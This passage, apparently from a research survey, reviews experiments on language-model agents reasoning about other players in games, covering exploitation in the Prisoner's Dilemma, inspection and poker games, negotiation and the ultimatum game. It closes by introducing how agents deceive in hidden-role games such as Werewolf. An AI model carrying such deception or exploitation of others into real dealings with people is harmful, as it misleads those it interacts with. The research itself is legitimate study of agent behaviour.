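Falcon 3B is the clearest case of exploitation. It stopped cooperating and gained 0.15 points a round, while its partners lost 2.63. Llama 8B shifted in the same direction, but much less. With Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, both sides lost. Qwen 7B cooperated more, and its partners gained almost as much as it lost.

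The three smallest models all received the new prompt in the same tournament, so some of the change in each one's results comes from the others' defections. Every participant except Falcon 3B ended with fewer points than before, including the fixed strategies. The larger models' results are easier to interpret because they faced only fixed strategies. However, Gunal and colleagues give no margins of error, and a change as small as Llama 8B's may be chance.

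Accuracy did not determine which models did well. Qwen 3B made the most accurate predictions of the six, at 81% correct, but lost more points than any other model in its tournament. Llama 3B predicted defection 97% of the time and was right in 68% of rounds overall. After mutual cooperation, it cooperated in 29% of rounds with the prompt, compared with 79% without it. Gunal and colleagues conclude that models often become more distrustful when prompted to consider the other player. That fits the two smallest Llama and Falcon models, but not Qwen 7B or Falcon 7B.

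### Better scores without better predictions

In games where the players' interests conflict, a prompted model can also improve its score without predicting well. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, which tested 251 people and 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of one of four models.

In their inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 for working when inspected or shirking when not, and nothing otherwise. The models and 67 of the people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked, accounted for how its own past choices might affect the employee's expectations, and added some randomness.

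Predict-then-act prompting raised the average payoff of all three models tested, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance.

| Model | Payoff without the prompt | Payoff with the prompt | Predictions with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Gemini did better with the prompt even though its predictions were worse than guesses. The explanation is how the models played without the prompt. DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and changed its choice from one round to the next 0.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 worked in 4.8% of rounds and changed its choice 4.4% of the time. An employer that keeps track of an employee who almost never works soon learns to inspect. DeepSeek's payoff of 18 means that the employer caught it shirking, or left it working for nothing,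 in 64% of rounds.

An employee who tossed a coin each round would earn 25 on average, whatever the employer did. DeepSeek could therefore gain 7 points just by becoming unpredictable. With the prompt, it worked in 40% of rounds and changed its choice in 39%. GPT-4.1 worked in 47% and changed its choice in 70%. Across the models and the human group, those that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

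The prediction also determined the prompted choice, which was to work if the model predicted an inspection and to shirk if it predicted none. A correct prediction therefore earned 50 and a wrong one nothing, so the payoffs imply that about 45% of Gemini's predictions were correct, 50% of DeepSeek's and 56% of GPT-4.1's. These figures agree with the direct tests of accuracy. Gemini's predictions were poor, but acting on them still earned more than its ordinary play, in which it lost 72% of rounds to the employer.

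Sohail and colleagues attribute the higher payoffs to better reasoning about the opponent. Only GPT-4.1's result clearly supports this, since a coin toss would have done about as well as prompted DeepSeek and better than prompted Gemini. They also fitted mathematical models of learning to the agents' choices. Prompted agents looked more like players that track an opponent, while unprompted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 looked more like players that repeat moves that had worked. The method partly produces this difference, because choices based on forecasts of an opponent tend to resemble those of a player who makes such forecasts.

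GPT-5, which reasons before answering, earned 26.6 without the prompt. Neither GPT-5 nor prompted GPT-4.1 differed reliably from the people. The study scored only the employee, so it does not show how much the employer lost when the employee improved.

Sohail and colleagues also used Rock, Paper, Scissors, a zero-sum game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The opponents were programs at three levels of sophistication. The simplest based its moves on its own past choices, the next tried to anticipate a player of that kind, and the most sophisticated reasoned one step further. Each model agent played 40 rounds against one of them, and each of 184 people played 40 rounds against all three.

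The prompt barely changed DeepSeek's overall payoff, but it changed which opponents DeepSeek did well against. Without the prompt, its average payoff fell by 0.233 points a round with each increase in the opponent's level, compared with 0.116 with the prompt. Prompted DeepSeek must therefore have scored lower against simpler opponents and higher against harder ones. Acting on a prediction is riskier here than in the inspection game, because a wrong prediction can lead to a loss as well as a missed win.

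GPT-5, again without the prompt, outscored the human players at every level and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. The comparison favours GPT-5 in some ways, because it saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier moves and choose within three seconds. GPT-5's advantage over DeepSeek is not evidence for predict-then-act prompting, since GPT-5 did not have to state a prediction.

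### Predicting opponents that adapt

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) separates good play from good prediction more directly. Language models played hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and move probabilities the researchers could read out exactly. In each round, both players chose one of two places. The seeker gained 1 point if they chose the same place and lost 1 if they didn't, and the hider got the opposite. Each match lasted 50 rounds, with 20 matches in each condition.

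Models either gave only their move or first described their opponent's strategy, predicted its next move and named their own best reply. Against an opponent that models how the other player learns, these extra steps raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as hider by 9.0 points a match, equivalent to turning four or five losing rounds into wins. As seeker, the model gained 1.7 points, which was within the margin of error. Qwen3.6-35B showed no clear change in either role.

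An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, did worse with the longer answer. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that is easy to beat once a player recognizes the rule, it scored 26.8 fewer points a match as seeker and 31.9 fewer as hider. Xie and colleagues caution that these comparisons combine older runs with different settings, and that one of the hider's instructions was ambiguous. Because the game is zero-sum, the points GPT-5.4 gained were points its opponent lost.

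The researchers then tested what held GPT-5.4 back, using recorded matches in which its answers could not affect later moves. They asked it to estimate what the opponent expected it to do next, which requires second-order theory of mind. Across 24 matches, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of one half, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013.

In a separate test of 54 decisions from six matches, replacing GPT-5.4's estimates with the opponent's actual beliefs raised the share of decisions in which it chose the best available move from 66.7% to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 could use correct information about its opponent but often failed to infer it from the game. Llama-3 70B, by contrast, lost points even when Riemer and colleagues told it the partner's next move. The two experiments used different games and prompts, so they do not establish that newer models can reliably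 act on predictions.

Training can improve play without solving either problem. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games to name the opponent's strategy, predict a move and choose a reply. The fine-tuned model then scored higher as both hider and seeker against the opponent that models how others learn. On six recorded matches, however, its confidence in its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 for a constant guess.

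## Language-model agents that keep written hypotheses about other players

With predict-then-act prompting, a model makes a fresh prediction each round. Other designs have the model write down hypotheses about each player and revisit them during the game. Hypothetical Minds, whose scoring rule appeared earlier, works this way. Cross and colleagues tested it in a joint task, a zero-sum game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their results show how the same module behaves under very different incentives.

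### How Hypothetical Minds works

The agent runs on GPT-4 and plays games from Melting Pot, a collection of tests in which agents meet unfamiliar players. In the Melting Pot versions of Rock, Paper, Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, players walk around a grid collecting coloured items that stand for moves, and they can't see what other players have collected. When one player fires a beam at another, the game scores them both by comparing the items they carry. After each of these encounters, the agent goes through five steps.

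1. GPT-4 works out what the opponent probably played from the agent's own items and reward.
2. The agent checks this against the predictions from its recorded hypotheses and updates their scores.
3. If no hypothesis has reached the 0.7 threshold, GPT-4 writes a new one. It sees the history of play and up to five of the best earlier hypotheses, which it can refine or repeat.
4. GPT-4 predicts the opponent's next move from the best hypothesis above the threshold, or from the newest one if none qualifies.
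5. GPT-4 chooses a reply and breaks it into subgoals, such as walking to a particular item. An ordinary pathfinding program carries them out.

The first step is a weak point because GPT-4 both makes the prediction and estimates what happened. If it misjudges the opponent's last move, a wrong hypothesis can gain points.

### Results by type of game

PlanReAct, the closest comparison, also uses a language model to write a general plan and turn it into subgoals, but it has no theory-of-mind module. Reflexion has no general plan, but it evaluates its own past actions. OPRE is a reinforcement learner that picks from a set of learned responses to other players. The table shows the agent's reward averaged over all the scenarios in each game, where a scenario is a particular type of partner or group of opponents.

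| Game | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking with a partner | 3 | 518 | 384 | 365 | 40 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 48.8 |

In the cooking game, the team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers, so the agent and its partner succeed together. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average with all three partners. Its lead was clearest with a skilled partner, where it scored 628 points to PlanReAct's 403. However, Cross and colleagues also gave it Reflexion's self-evaluation in this game, so the theory-of-mind module alone may not explain the difference. Even with a partner that never moved, Hypothetical Minds scored 427 points, 134 more than PlanReAct, but Reflexion came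 close with 398.

In two-player Rock, Paper, Scissors, Hypothetical Minds earned little or nothing until a hypothesis neared the threshold, and then won consistently. It did best against opponents that always made the same move. A harder opponent always played whatever would have beaten the agent's previous move. A player who recognizes this can win every round, but Hypothetical Minds scored 23.2 and PlanReAct 21.1, a difference well within the margin of error. In the eight-player version, Hypothetical Minds had the highest score in six of eight scenarios.

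The module helped least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. ReAct, a simpler agent that plans its moves without a general strategy or a module, averaged 39.2, close to Hypothetical Minds. OPRE did best overall, and Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to its collecting items more efficiently. GPT-4 often sent its agent across the map for items when others were nearby.

The published results for this game include only the agent's own reward, so most of them cannot be classified as cooperation or exploitation. Hypothetical Minds scored 78.7 and PlanReAct scored 78.8 against a partner that almost always cooperated. A score of about 79 could come from 26 rounds of mutual cooperation, which would give the partner about as much, or from 16 rounds of defection by the agent, which would give the partner nothing.

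Under the standard rules, a tit-for-tat partner never outscores its opponent and never finishes more than 5 points behind, so its score can be estimated from the opponent's. Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 against this partner and PlanReAct earned 42.2. The partner therefore earned at least 47.5 with Hypothetical Minds and at most 42.2 with PlanReAct, so both players gained from the module. These bounds are approximate because Melting Pot's payoffs also depend on the mix of items each player carries. Cross and colleagues explain that Hypothetical Minds was forgiving enough to avoid the cycles of alternating defection that the other language-model agents fell into. It also did better than those agents against two partners that defected until punished and then reciprocated.

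### Removing parts of the module

Cross and colleagues compared the full agent with four reduced versions, but only in two-player Rock, Paper, Scissors, so this ablation does not show which parts help an agent cooperate.

The simplest version of the agent handled every theory-of-mind step in a single request to GPT-4. Splitting the steps into separate requests improved the results, and scoring the hypotheses improved them further. GPT-4 could only sometimes identify an opponent's strategy by reasoning alone. With scoring, the agent averaged more than 10 points in every scenario, whether or not it also refined its hypotheses. Refinement helped most against the opponent that countered the agent's last move.

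The fourth version kept scoring and refinement but dropped the theory-of-mind prompts. It did well against opponents that adapted and poorly against those that never changed. Against an opponent that always played rock, it wrote a plan to add some randomness after each win, although the best reply was paper every time. But this version also scored its hypotheses by the reward they earned or would have earned, rather than by how well they predicted the opponent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

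Most of the benefit came from keeping any hypotheses at all. Keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have made play worse.

### Opponent notes in poker

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) gave their agents more freedom over what to record. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas Hold'em poker for up to 100 hands per session. In 10 of the 20 sessions, each agent could keep notes in a file between hands. In the other 10, agents were forbidden to create or read files. Five sessions in each group included advice on poker strategy.

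Claude Sonnet then rated the notes from 0 to 5, and GPT-4o checked a sample of 127. The two models gave the same rating about 80% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

| Level | Content of the notes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent |
| 1 | How often the opponent does something |
| 2 | A trait, such as aggressive |
| 3 | A prediction of what the opponent will do in a given situation |
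| 4 | A plan based on the agent's view of the opponent |
| 5 | What the opponent believes about the agent |

Level 5 corresponds to second-order theory of mind. The maximum level per session averaged 3.0 with notes and poker advice and 2.8 with notes alone, and it was 0 in every session without notes. Lin and Hou say that individual agents often reached level 5, which is hard to reconcile with these maximums. They conclude that memory is necessary for this behaviour, but the scale applies only to written notes, so agents that could not write any were bound to score 0, whatever they inferred about their opponents.

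The agents' play gives more independent evidence. Among agents given poker advice, those with memory made 67% of their decisions in line with a standard chart of which starting hands to play, compared with 79% for those without memory. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from the chart as attempts to exploit particular opponents. In one example, an agent noted that an opponent named Doyle gave up under pressure late in a hand. It then raised three times in a row with weak cards until Doyle folded.

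But the chart is designed for larger tables and is too cautious for three players, so agents that deviate from it may still be playing well. The agents' descriptions of their opponents were right in only 55.4% of 56 cases, which is not reliably better than chance. The prompt without poker advice also included an instruction to track opponents, so the behaviour was not wholly spontaneous.

The study also cannot show that memory helped players win more chips. All three players in a session had the same access to notes, and any chips one player won came from the others, so average winnings were zero in both conditions. The gap between the richest and poorest player was wider with memory, but the increase was not statistically significant.

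A later experiment, *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), did measure winnings. It compared how models performed with and without their notes from an earlier session. Each player began with 1,000 chips. With the notes, GPT-5.4 finished with about 115 more chips per session, but Kimi K2 finished with 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 with 43 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, with ten pairs of sessions per model. Singla and colleagues suggest that Kimi relied too heavily on outdated notes.

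### Using a model of a partner to teach it

The agents in *MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) keep similar records to help another player. In the building game Minecraft, a novice running on a weaker language model attempts a task and, if it fails, asks an expert running on GPT-4 for advice. The expert updates its written account of what the novice believes and wants, describes the situation from the novice's point of view, and then replies.

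In the ablation, the expert either did or did not take the novice's perspective before replying. The task was to collect a block of dirt, and each condition had 24 trials.

| Rounds of conversation | With perspective-taking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% |

The final difference was only three trials, 16 successes against 13, but it grew with each round, as we would expect if the expert was gradually learning what the novice had misunderstood.

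A model of someone's beliefs is less useful if the modeller does not notice that the beliefs are false. In one example, the novice wants a wooden axe before cutting its first log. The expert records that the novice "knows" it needs one and explains how to make it out of wood, although a player can break a log by hand. Two weak agents without an expert could also mislead each other. With the full design, pairs of Mistral-7B agents did slightly worse at collecting dirt than one agent alone, and their success at collecting wood fell by 12.5 percentage points.

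### When partners reason to different depths

Even when both partners predict sensibly and want the same outcome, their predictions can clash. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A. Each player's next choice depends on its order of theory of mind, and an agent of order zero does not model its partner.

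| Agent's order | What it expects its partner to choose | Its own next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No separate prediction | B, because the partner last chose A |
| First | B, because it assumes a zero-order partner | A |
| Second | A, because it assumes a first-order partner | B |

Two first-order agents both stay with A because each expects the other to switch. Two second-order agents both switch and collide again, as do a zero-order and a second-order agent. Only pairs exactly one order apart coordinate, because only then is the higher-order agent's assumption about its partner correct.

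Mu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, running each pairing 30 times. They also gave the agents two tasks that required getting past each other on a grid and one that required cooking together. The table gives the range of averages, counting each failed run as taking the maximum number of steps.

| Task | One order apart | Other pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently, points out of 75 | 75 | 0 |
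| Wider grid, steps out of 30 | 6 | 23–30 |
| Narrow grid, steps out of 30 | 7–8 | 30 |
| Cooking, steps out of 100 | 44–51 | 84–100 |

In the choosing game, giving a first-order module to one of two zero-order agents raises both agents' scores from 0 to 75. Giving the other agent one as well brings both scores back to 0, even though the agents have identical interests and neither is trying to exploit the other.

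To address this, Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It predicts the next move of a zero-, first- and second-order partner, tracks which predictions come true, and responds according to its estimate. It scored at least 70 out of 75 points with partners of fixed order. But two copies that always followed whichever prediction had been most accurate so far scored 0 when paired, apparently because they kept adjusting in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the predictions at random, favouring the more accurate ones, averaged 68.

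Mismatches matter less when there are more ways to coordinate. With three options and more random choices, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points. One pair that was one order apart scored only 46.5.

### The same module with different goals

Hypothetical Minds used much the same cycle of writing hypotheses, testing them and choosing a response in all its games, but Cross and colleagues varied the goal in the prompt. In the eight-player Rock, Paper, Scissors game, they told the agent to seek out opponents it could exploit. In the cooking game, they told it to aim for the highest collective reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they told it to aim for its own reward over the whole game and reminded it to consider long-term consequences.

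The reward view would explain why the same module could take points from opponents in one game and earn points for a team in another. The experiment supports that view only weakly, because the instructions changed along with the payoffs.

The scoring rule may limit exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose one hypothesis is that the partner always cooperates, and another is that it cooperates until the agent defects and then never again. As long as the agent cooperates, both hypotheses predict the same moves and earn the same score. The agent has to defect to find out which is right, but if the second is right, defecting once ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

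## Who gains in negotiation when one side models the other

In most of the games discussed so far, the players knew what each outcome was worth to both of them. Negotiators often don't know what the other side wants. An agent that works it out can look for trades that make both sides better off, or estimate how little its partner would accept.

Suppose an agent and its partner have to divide four hours of microscope time and four hours of computer time. A microscope hour is worth 3 points to the agent and 1 to its partner, and a computer hour is worth 1 to the agent and 3 to its partner. If they cannot agree, they split both equally.

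| Outcome | Agent | Partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, so each gets half of both | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Agent gets the microscope, partner gets the computer | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| The same, but the agent also gets one computer hour | 13 | 9 | 22 |

An agent that assumes its partner values the hours the same way it does finds nothing to trade. If it learns what its partner wants, it can propose the swap, which gives each of them 4 more points. But it can also infer that its partner would accept 9 points rather than fall back on 8. If the agent holds out for the extra computer hour, it gains 1 point compared with the swap and its partner loses 3.

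Under the payoff definition, the last deal is cooperative if the two sides would otherwise have reached no deal, and exploitative if they would otherwise have made the even swap.

### Bargaining at different orders of theory of mind

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, measured both effects in simulations. They wanted to know why people evolved the ability to reason about what others think of them. One hypothesis holds that theory of mind helped people to deceive and outcompete each other, and another that it helped them to cooperate. A third says that higher orders are useful in situations that mix the two, such as negotiation.

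The agents played Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study bargaining. Two players start at the centre of a five-by-five board, each with four coloured chips and a private goal at least three steps away. To move onto a tile, a player must hand in a chip of that tile's colour. A player earns 100 points for each step towards its goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, the players take turns proposing a new division of the chips. Each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or withdraw, in which case both keep their original chips. Both players lose 1 point for every round of negotiation.

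In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take two steps and has two grey chips left over, for a score of 300. It needs one white chip to reach its goal, and its partner has three. If the partner has no use for white or grey chips except as spares, a trade that gets the agent to its goal is worth 550 points in total, however many chips change hands. (These figures leave out the small cost of each round.)

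| Agent gives | Agent gets | Agent's gain | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey | Two white | 600 | −50 |
| One grey | One white | 550 | 0 |
| Two grey | One white | 500 | 50 |

A zero-order agent does not model its partner's goal. To estimate the chance that its partner will accept an offer, it uses the rate at which partners have accepted offers with the same number of chips going each way. If partners accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, its initial estimate for such an offer is 88%. In the example, it would then ask for two white chips in return for one grey only if it estimated the chance of acceptance at above 73%, since 600 × 0.73 is about 500 × 0.88.

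The agent revises these estimates each time its partner makes an offer. It compares each of its own possible offers with the partner's. For every colour in which its own offer would give the partner fewer chips, it multiplies that offer's estimated chance of acceptance by 1 − λ, where λ is its learning speed. If λ is 0.2, the estimate for an offer that gives fewer chips in two colours drops from 88% to 56%. An agent with λ at 0 never revises its estimates, so it keeps repeating its favourite offer.

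A first-order agent tries to infer its partner's goal. It rules out goals under which the partner's offer would not have raised the partner's score, and treats a goal as less likely if the partner could have made a much better offer for reaching it. It also predicts how the partner will respond to each offer, assuming they both learn at the same speed.

A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal. In the paper's examples, one offer would let a first-order partner rule out five possible goals, and another only two. The agent can make its interests clear to get a more useful counteroffer, or hide them and exaggerate the value of the chips it already has, depending on which it expects to raise its own score.

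### What each order does to the two payoffs

de Weerd and colleagues ran every pairing of orders at a range of learning speeds, with ten runs of 1,000 games after a training phase. Each game used a new board. They left out games in which a player could reach its goal without trading.

| Orders of the two agents | Individual payoffs | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | Each usually gains by adjusting less | Over 400 points at best, but no gain if neither adjusts |
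| First and zero | A zero-order agent that never adjusts gets the larger share | No improvement on two zero-order agents |
| First and first | The slower learner generally gets the larger share | Highest when both learn fast |
| Second and first | The second-order agent usually gets the larger share | Depends mostly on how fast the first-order agent learns |
| Second and second | Similar shares | Highest at the learning speeds that are also best for each agent |

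Two zero-order agents could do very well together. With learning speeds of about 0.2, they reached agreement in 4.4 turns on average. But each could get more by conceding more slowly, and if both stopped conceding, negotiations failed. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue from the payoffs that natural selection would push such agents towards failure, but they did not simulate an evolving population.

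A first-order agent can prevent this failure. As the responder, it reached deals that left both sides better off on average, even with a zero-order partner that never adjusted. Both players do better than they would if neither conceded, so the module makes the agent more cooperative by the payoff definition. But the stubborn partner gains more, because the first-order agent concedes and accepts a small gain over none. GPT-4 did much the same in the Battle of the Sexes when Akata and colleagues paired it with a program that always chose its own preferred option.

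The module could also prevent a deal. When a first-order agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less had to make the opening offer to a zero-order partner, it withdrew at once and both players gained nothing. It assumed that its partner adjusted as slowly as it did, and concluded that it would lose more by bargaining than it would gain.

Second-order agents outscored their first-order partners in most conditions, even when they misjudged how fast the partner learned. This may not be exploitation, because de Weerd and colleagues mainly compare the two agents' scores within each pairing, rather than comparing the partner's score with what it would have earned with another first-order agent. When both agents were second order, neither had an incentive to choose a learning speed that reduced the joint payoff. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this cooperation to "calculated selfishness", since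 neither agent's goal included the other's score.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the joint payoff did not rise with each order of theory of mind. Even the best pairs of second-order agents earned less in total than the best pairs of zero-order agents, partly because the second-order agents spent rounds on offers they expected their partners to reject. In these simulations, theory of mind mainly made it less profitable to hold out at the other side's expense.

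The advantage of each order also depends on the bargaining rules. In the group's earlier simulations of single-offer negotiations, first-order agents got more for themselves than zero-order agents, and second-order agents got more than first-order ones. Orders above the second brought no further gain. A zero-order agent cannot wear its partner down when there is only one offer, which may be why first-order agents did better there.

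Theory of mind also seems to help less when the situation is familiar. A zero-order agent relies on past acceptance rates, which are a better guide when the same negotiation keeps recurring. In a simple bargaining game of that kind, David Pynadath and colleagues found that theory of mind helped only marginally. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij extended their agents to single-offer negotiations among three players and reached the conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*.

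### People bargaining with the same agents

The 2015 paper also reports an experiment in which 27 students played Colored Trails against the computer agents. Each student played eight games against an agent of each order, with at most six offers per game and no penalty per round. The three students with the highest scores won small cash prizes.

Students outscored the zero-order agent by 60 points. The first-order agent outscored students by 50, and the second-order agent's scores did not differ significantly from theirs. Games with the second-order agent also tended to end closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing, while games with the first-order agent ended further from it. de Weerd and colleagues found that both sides generally gained and that neither systematically exploited the other.

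The first-order agent thus did better against people than the simulations would suggest, perhaps because people are not inflexible zero-order agents. De Weerd and colleagues used a third-order agent to classify the students' offers, which looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning. The offers looked most like second-order reasoning when the opponent was also second-order, although nobody had told the students that their opponents differed in this way.

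However, each order of agent had its own set of eight boards, which the researchers had picked because simulations predicted different outcomes for different orders. Some of the differences in score could therefore come from the boards. Comparing all three agents on the same boards would show more clearly how each affected the students' payoffs.

Both sides ended with about 15 more points on average when the computer made the first offer than when the student did. With the second-order agent, though, students did better if they went first. Zero- and first-order agents open with offers they expect their partner to accept, whereas second-order agents often open with an offer meant to change what their partner believes, which tends to be less generous.

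### Language models in the ultimatum game

A good trade in Colored Trails raises the players' joint payoff. The ultimatum game splits a fixed sum, so players can raise their joint payoff only by agreeing more often.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* reports 2,700 simulated games with six language models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In each game, the proposer could make up to five offers for splitting $10, and both players got nothing if the responder refused them all. The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gave nine pairings.

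They also used five reasoning conditions. Players either received no instruction to reason or were told to think step by step, to describe their own beliefs, desires and intentions, to describe the other player's, or to describe both. The researchers call describing one's own mind zero-order theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues' zero-order agents predict their partner's behaviour, but players in this condition aren't asked to. Each model played ten games with every combination of roles and reasoning instruction. Both players in a game used the same model and received the same instruction, so the experiment does not show what happens when only one side models the other.

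The main outcome was how far a player's behaviour deviated from an assumed human norm for its role. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to open by asking for at least 70% of the money, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for at most 30%. They expected a greedy responder to accept at least 60% for itself, a fair one exactly 50% and a selfless one at most 40%. A lower deviation therefore doesn't mean that a player was more generous. If a greedy proposer raises its opening demand from $6 to $7, its deviation falls from 1 to 0, but a partner who accepts gets $1 less.

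The table shows how each instruction changed the deviation from the norm, in dollars, compared with thinking step by step. For opening and accepted offers, a negative number means behaviour closer to the norm. For rejected offers, a positive number is better, because the researchers wanted players to reject offers far from the norm.

| Instruction | Opening offer | Accepted offer | Rejected offer |
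|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.140 | +0.258 | −0.387 |
| Describe own mind | −0.120 | −0.172 | +0.047 |
| Describe the other's mind | −0.164 | −0.031 | −0.143 |
| Describe both | −0.139 | −0.253 | −0.208 |

Opening offers were about 16 cents closer to the norm when the model described the other player's mind than when it was asked to think step by step, but they were also 14 cents closer when it was given no instruction. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from dropping the step-by-step instruction, and the remaining 2 cents are weak evidence that theory of mind helped. Describing both players' minds looks more helpful for accepted offers, which were 51 cents closer to the norm than with no instruction.

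These estimates treat all the games as independent, although ten games with the same model, roles and instruction are likely to resemble one another. The researchers therefore ran a mixed-effects analysis, which gives each of the 270 combinations its own baseline. Only one of the eight reasoning effects that had been statistically significant remained so, and the evidence for it was weaker. This was the effect on opening offers of describing the other's mind, which is still measured against thinking step by step.

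Even this result depends on how strictly the researchers define fairness. In a separate check, they counted any opening demand between 30% and 70% as fair. The effect of describing the other's mind then shrank to 0.071 and was no longer significant, while giving no instruction had the largest effect, at 0.107. (This check used the original method, not the mixed-effects analysis.)

### Why greedy proposers settled for less

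The researchers published a correction in October 2026. The earlier version had reported that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they gave up their greedy strategies, because the analysis mistakenly included combinations of role and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected results, players almost always chose strategies that fitted their roles, and they came closer to the norms when they did. For example, greedy proposers labelled their opening offer greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games.

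Greedy proposers ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative keeps them from fully playing a selfish role. But the 70% norm applies to the opening offer, and the final split also depends on what the responder refuses.

A small follow-up with newer models suggests that refusals matter. Claude Opus 4.8, playing a greedy proposer, split the money evenly with fair and greedy responders, but it seems to have held out until the deadline before giving way. Its opening offers had a deviation of zero, so it must have started by asking for at least 70%, and these games lasted 4.9 to 5 rounds on average. The researchers instead describe Claude as proposing an even split. When the responder was selfless, Claude kept about 90% in the first round.

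The researchers told every proposer to maximize its share of the money, including those they had just told to be selfless. In one game, a selfless Llama 3.1 chose an even split in its reasoning but then demanded $8 of the $10. Some of the selfless players' departures from the norm may therefore come from these contradictory instructions.

### What the responders earned

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* lists both players' payouts, but its regressions test only the deviation from norms. For the newer models, readers can compare the payouts directly with and without theory-of-mind reasoning. The table gives the total payouts for three of these models, first for the proposer and then for the responder. Each total covers 30 games, ten with each type of responder, so the two players could earn at most $300 together.

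| Model | Proposer's role | No reasoning instruction | Both players describe both minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Greedy | $185, $115 | $155, $145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Greedy | $190, $110 | $189, $111 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Greedy | $200, $70 | $187, $93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selfless | $44, $206 | $108, $192 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selfless | $0, $300 | $64, $216 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Selfless | $57, $53 | $41, $149 |

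Theory-of-mind reasoning did not help greedy proposers take more from their partners overall. With Gemini and GPT-5.4 nano, responders earned more and proposers earned less, and with Claude almost nothing changed. But when GPT-5.4 nano played a greedy proposer against a selfless responder, the proposer's total rose from $60 to $78 with the reasoning and the responder's fell from $30 to $22, which is exploitation by the payoff definition.

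As selfless proposers, Gemini and Claude kept more for themselves when both players described both minds. This again counts as exploitation by the payoff definition, even though it made the split more even.

The joint payoff changed mainly because the number of deals changed. GPT-5.4 nano reached agreement in 38 of 60 games without a reasoning instruction and in 47 with both minds described. When two Gemini players were both told to be selfless, they agreed in 5 of 10 games without the reasoning and in all 10 with it. With two selfless Claude players, deals fell from 10 to 8. The follow-up had only ten games per condition and no statistical tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

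The assigned role usually mattered more than the reasoning instruction. Without that instruction, Claude kept $190 as a greedy proposer and nothing as a selfless one. This fits the reward view, though a role in a prompt is not a trained reward. Both players received the instruction, so the extra money that went to responders could have come from their better bargaining, more generous proposers, or both. Researchers would have to give the instruction to one player at a time and compare both payouts to separate these explanations.

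## Deceiving and detecting deception in Werewolf, Avalon and similar games

In a hidden-role game, some players can hardly win unless the others believe something false about them. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, define deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver considers false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. A deceiver therefore has to understand that others can hold false beliefs, as Keller and Eisenmann note in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

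In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a seven-player version with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Only the werewolves know who is on which side. Each night they choose a victim, the Seer finds out whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. By day, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers' side wins when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win when the two sides are equal in number.

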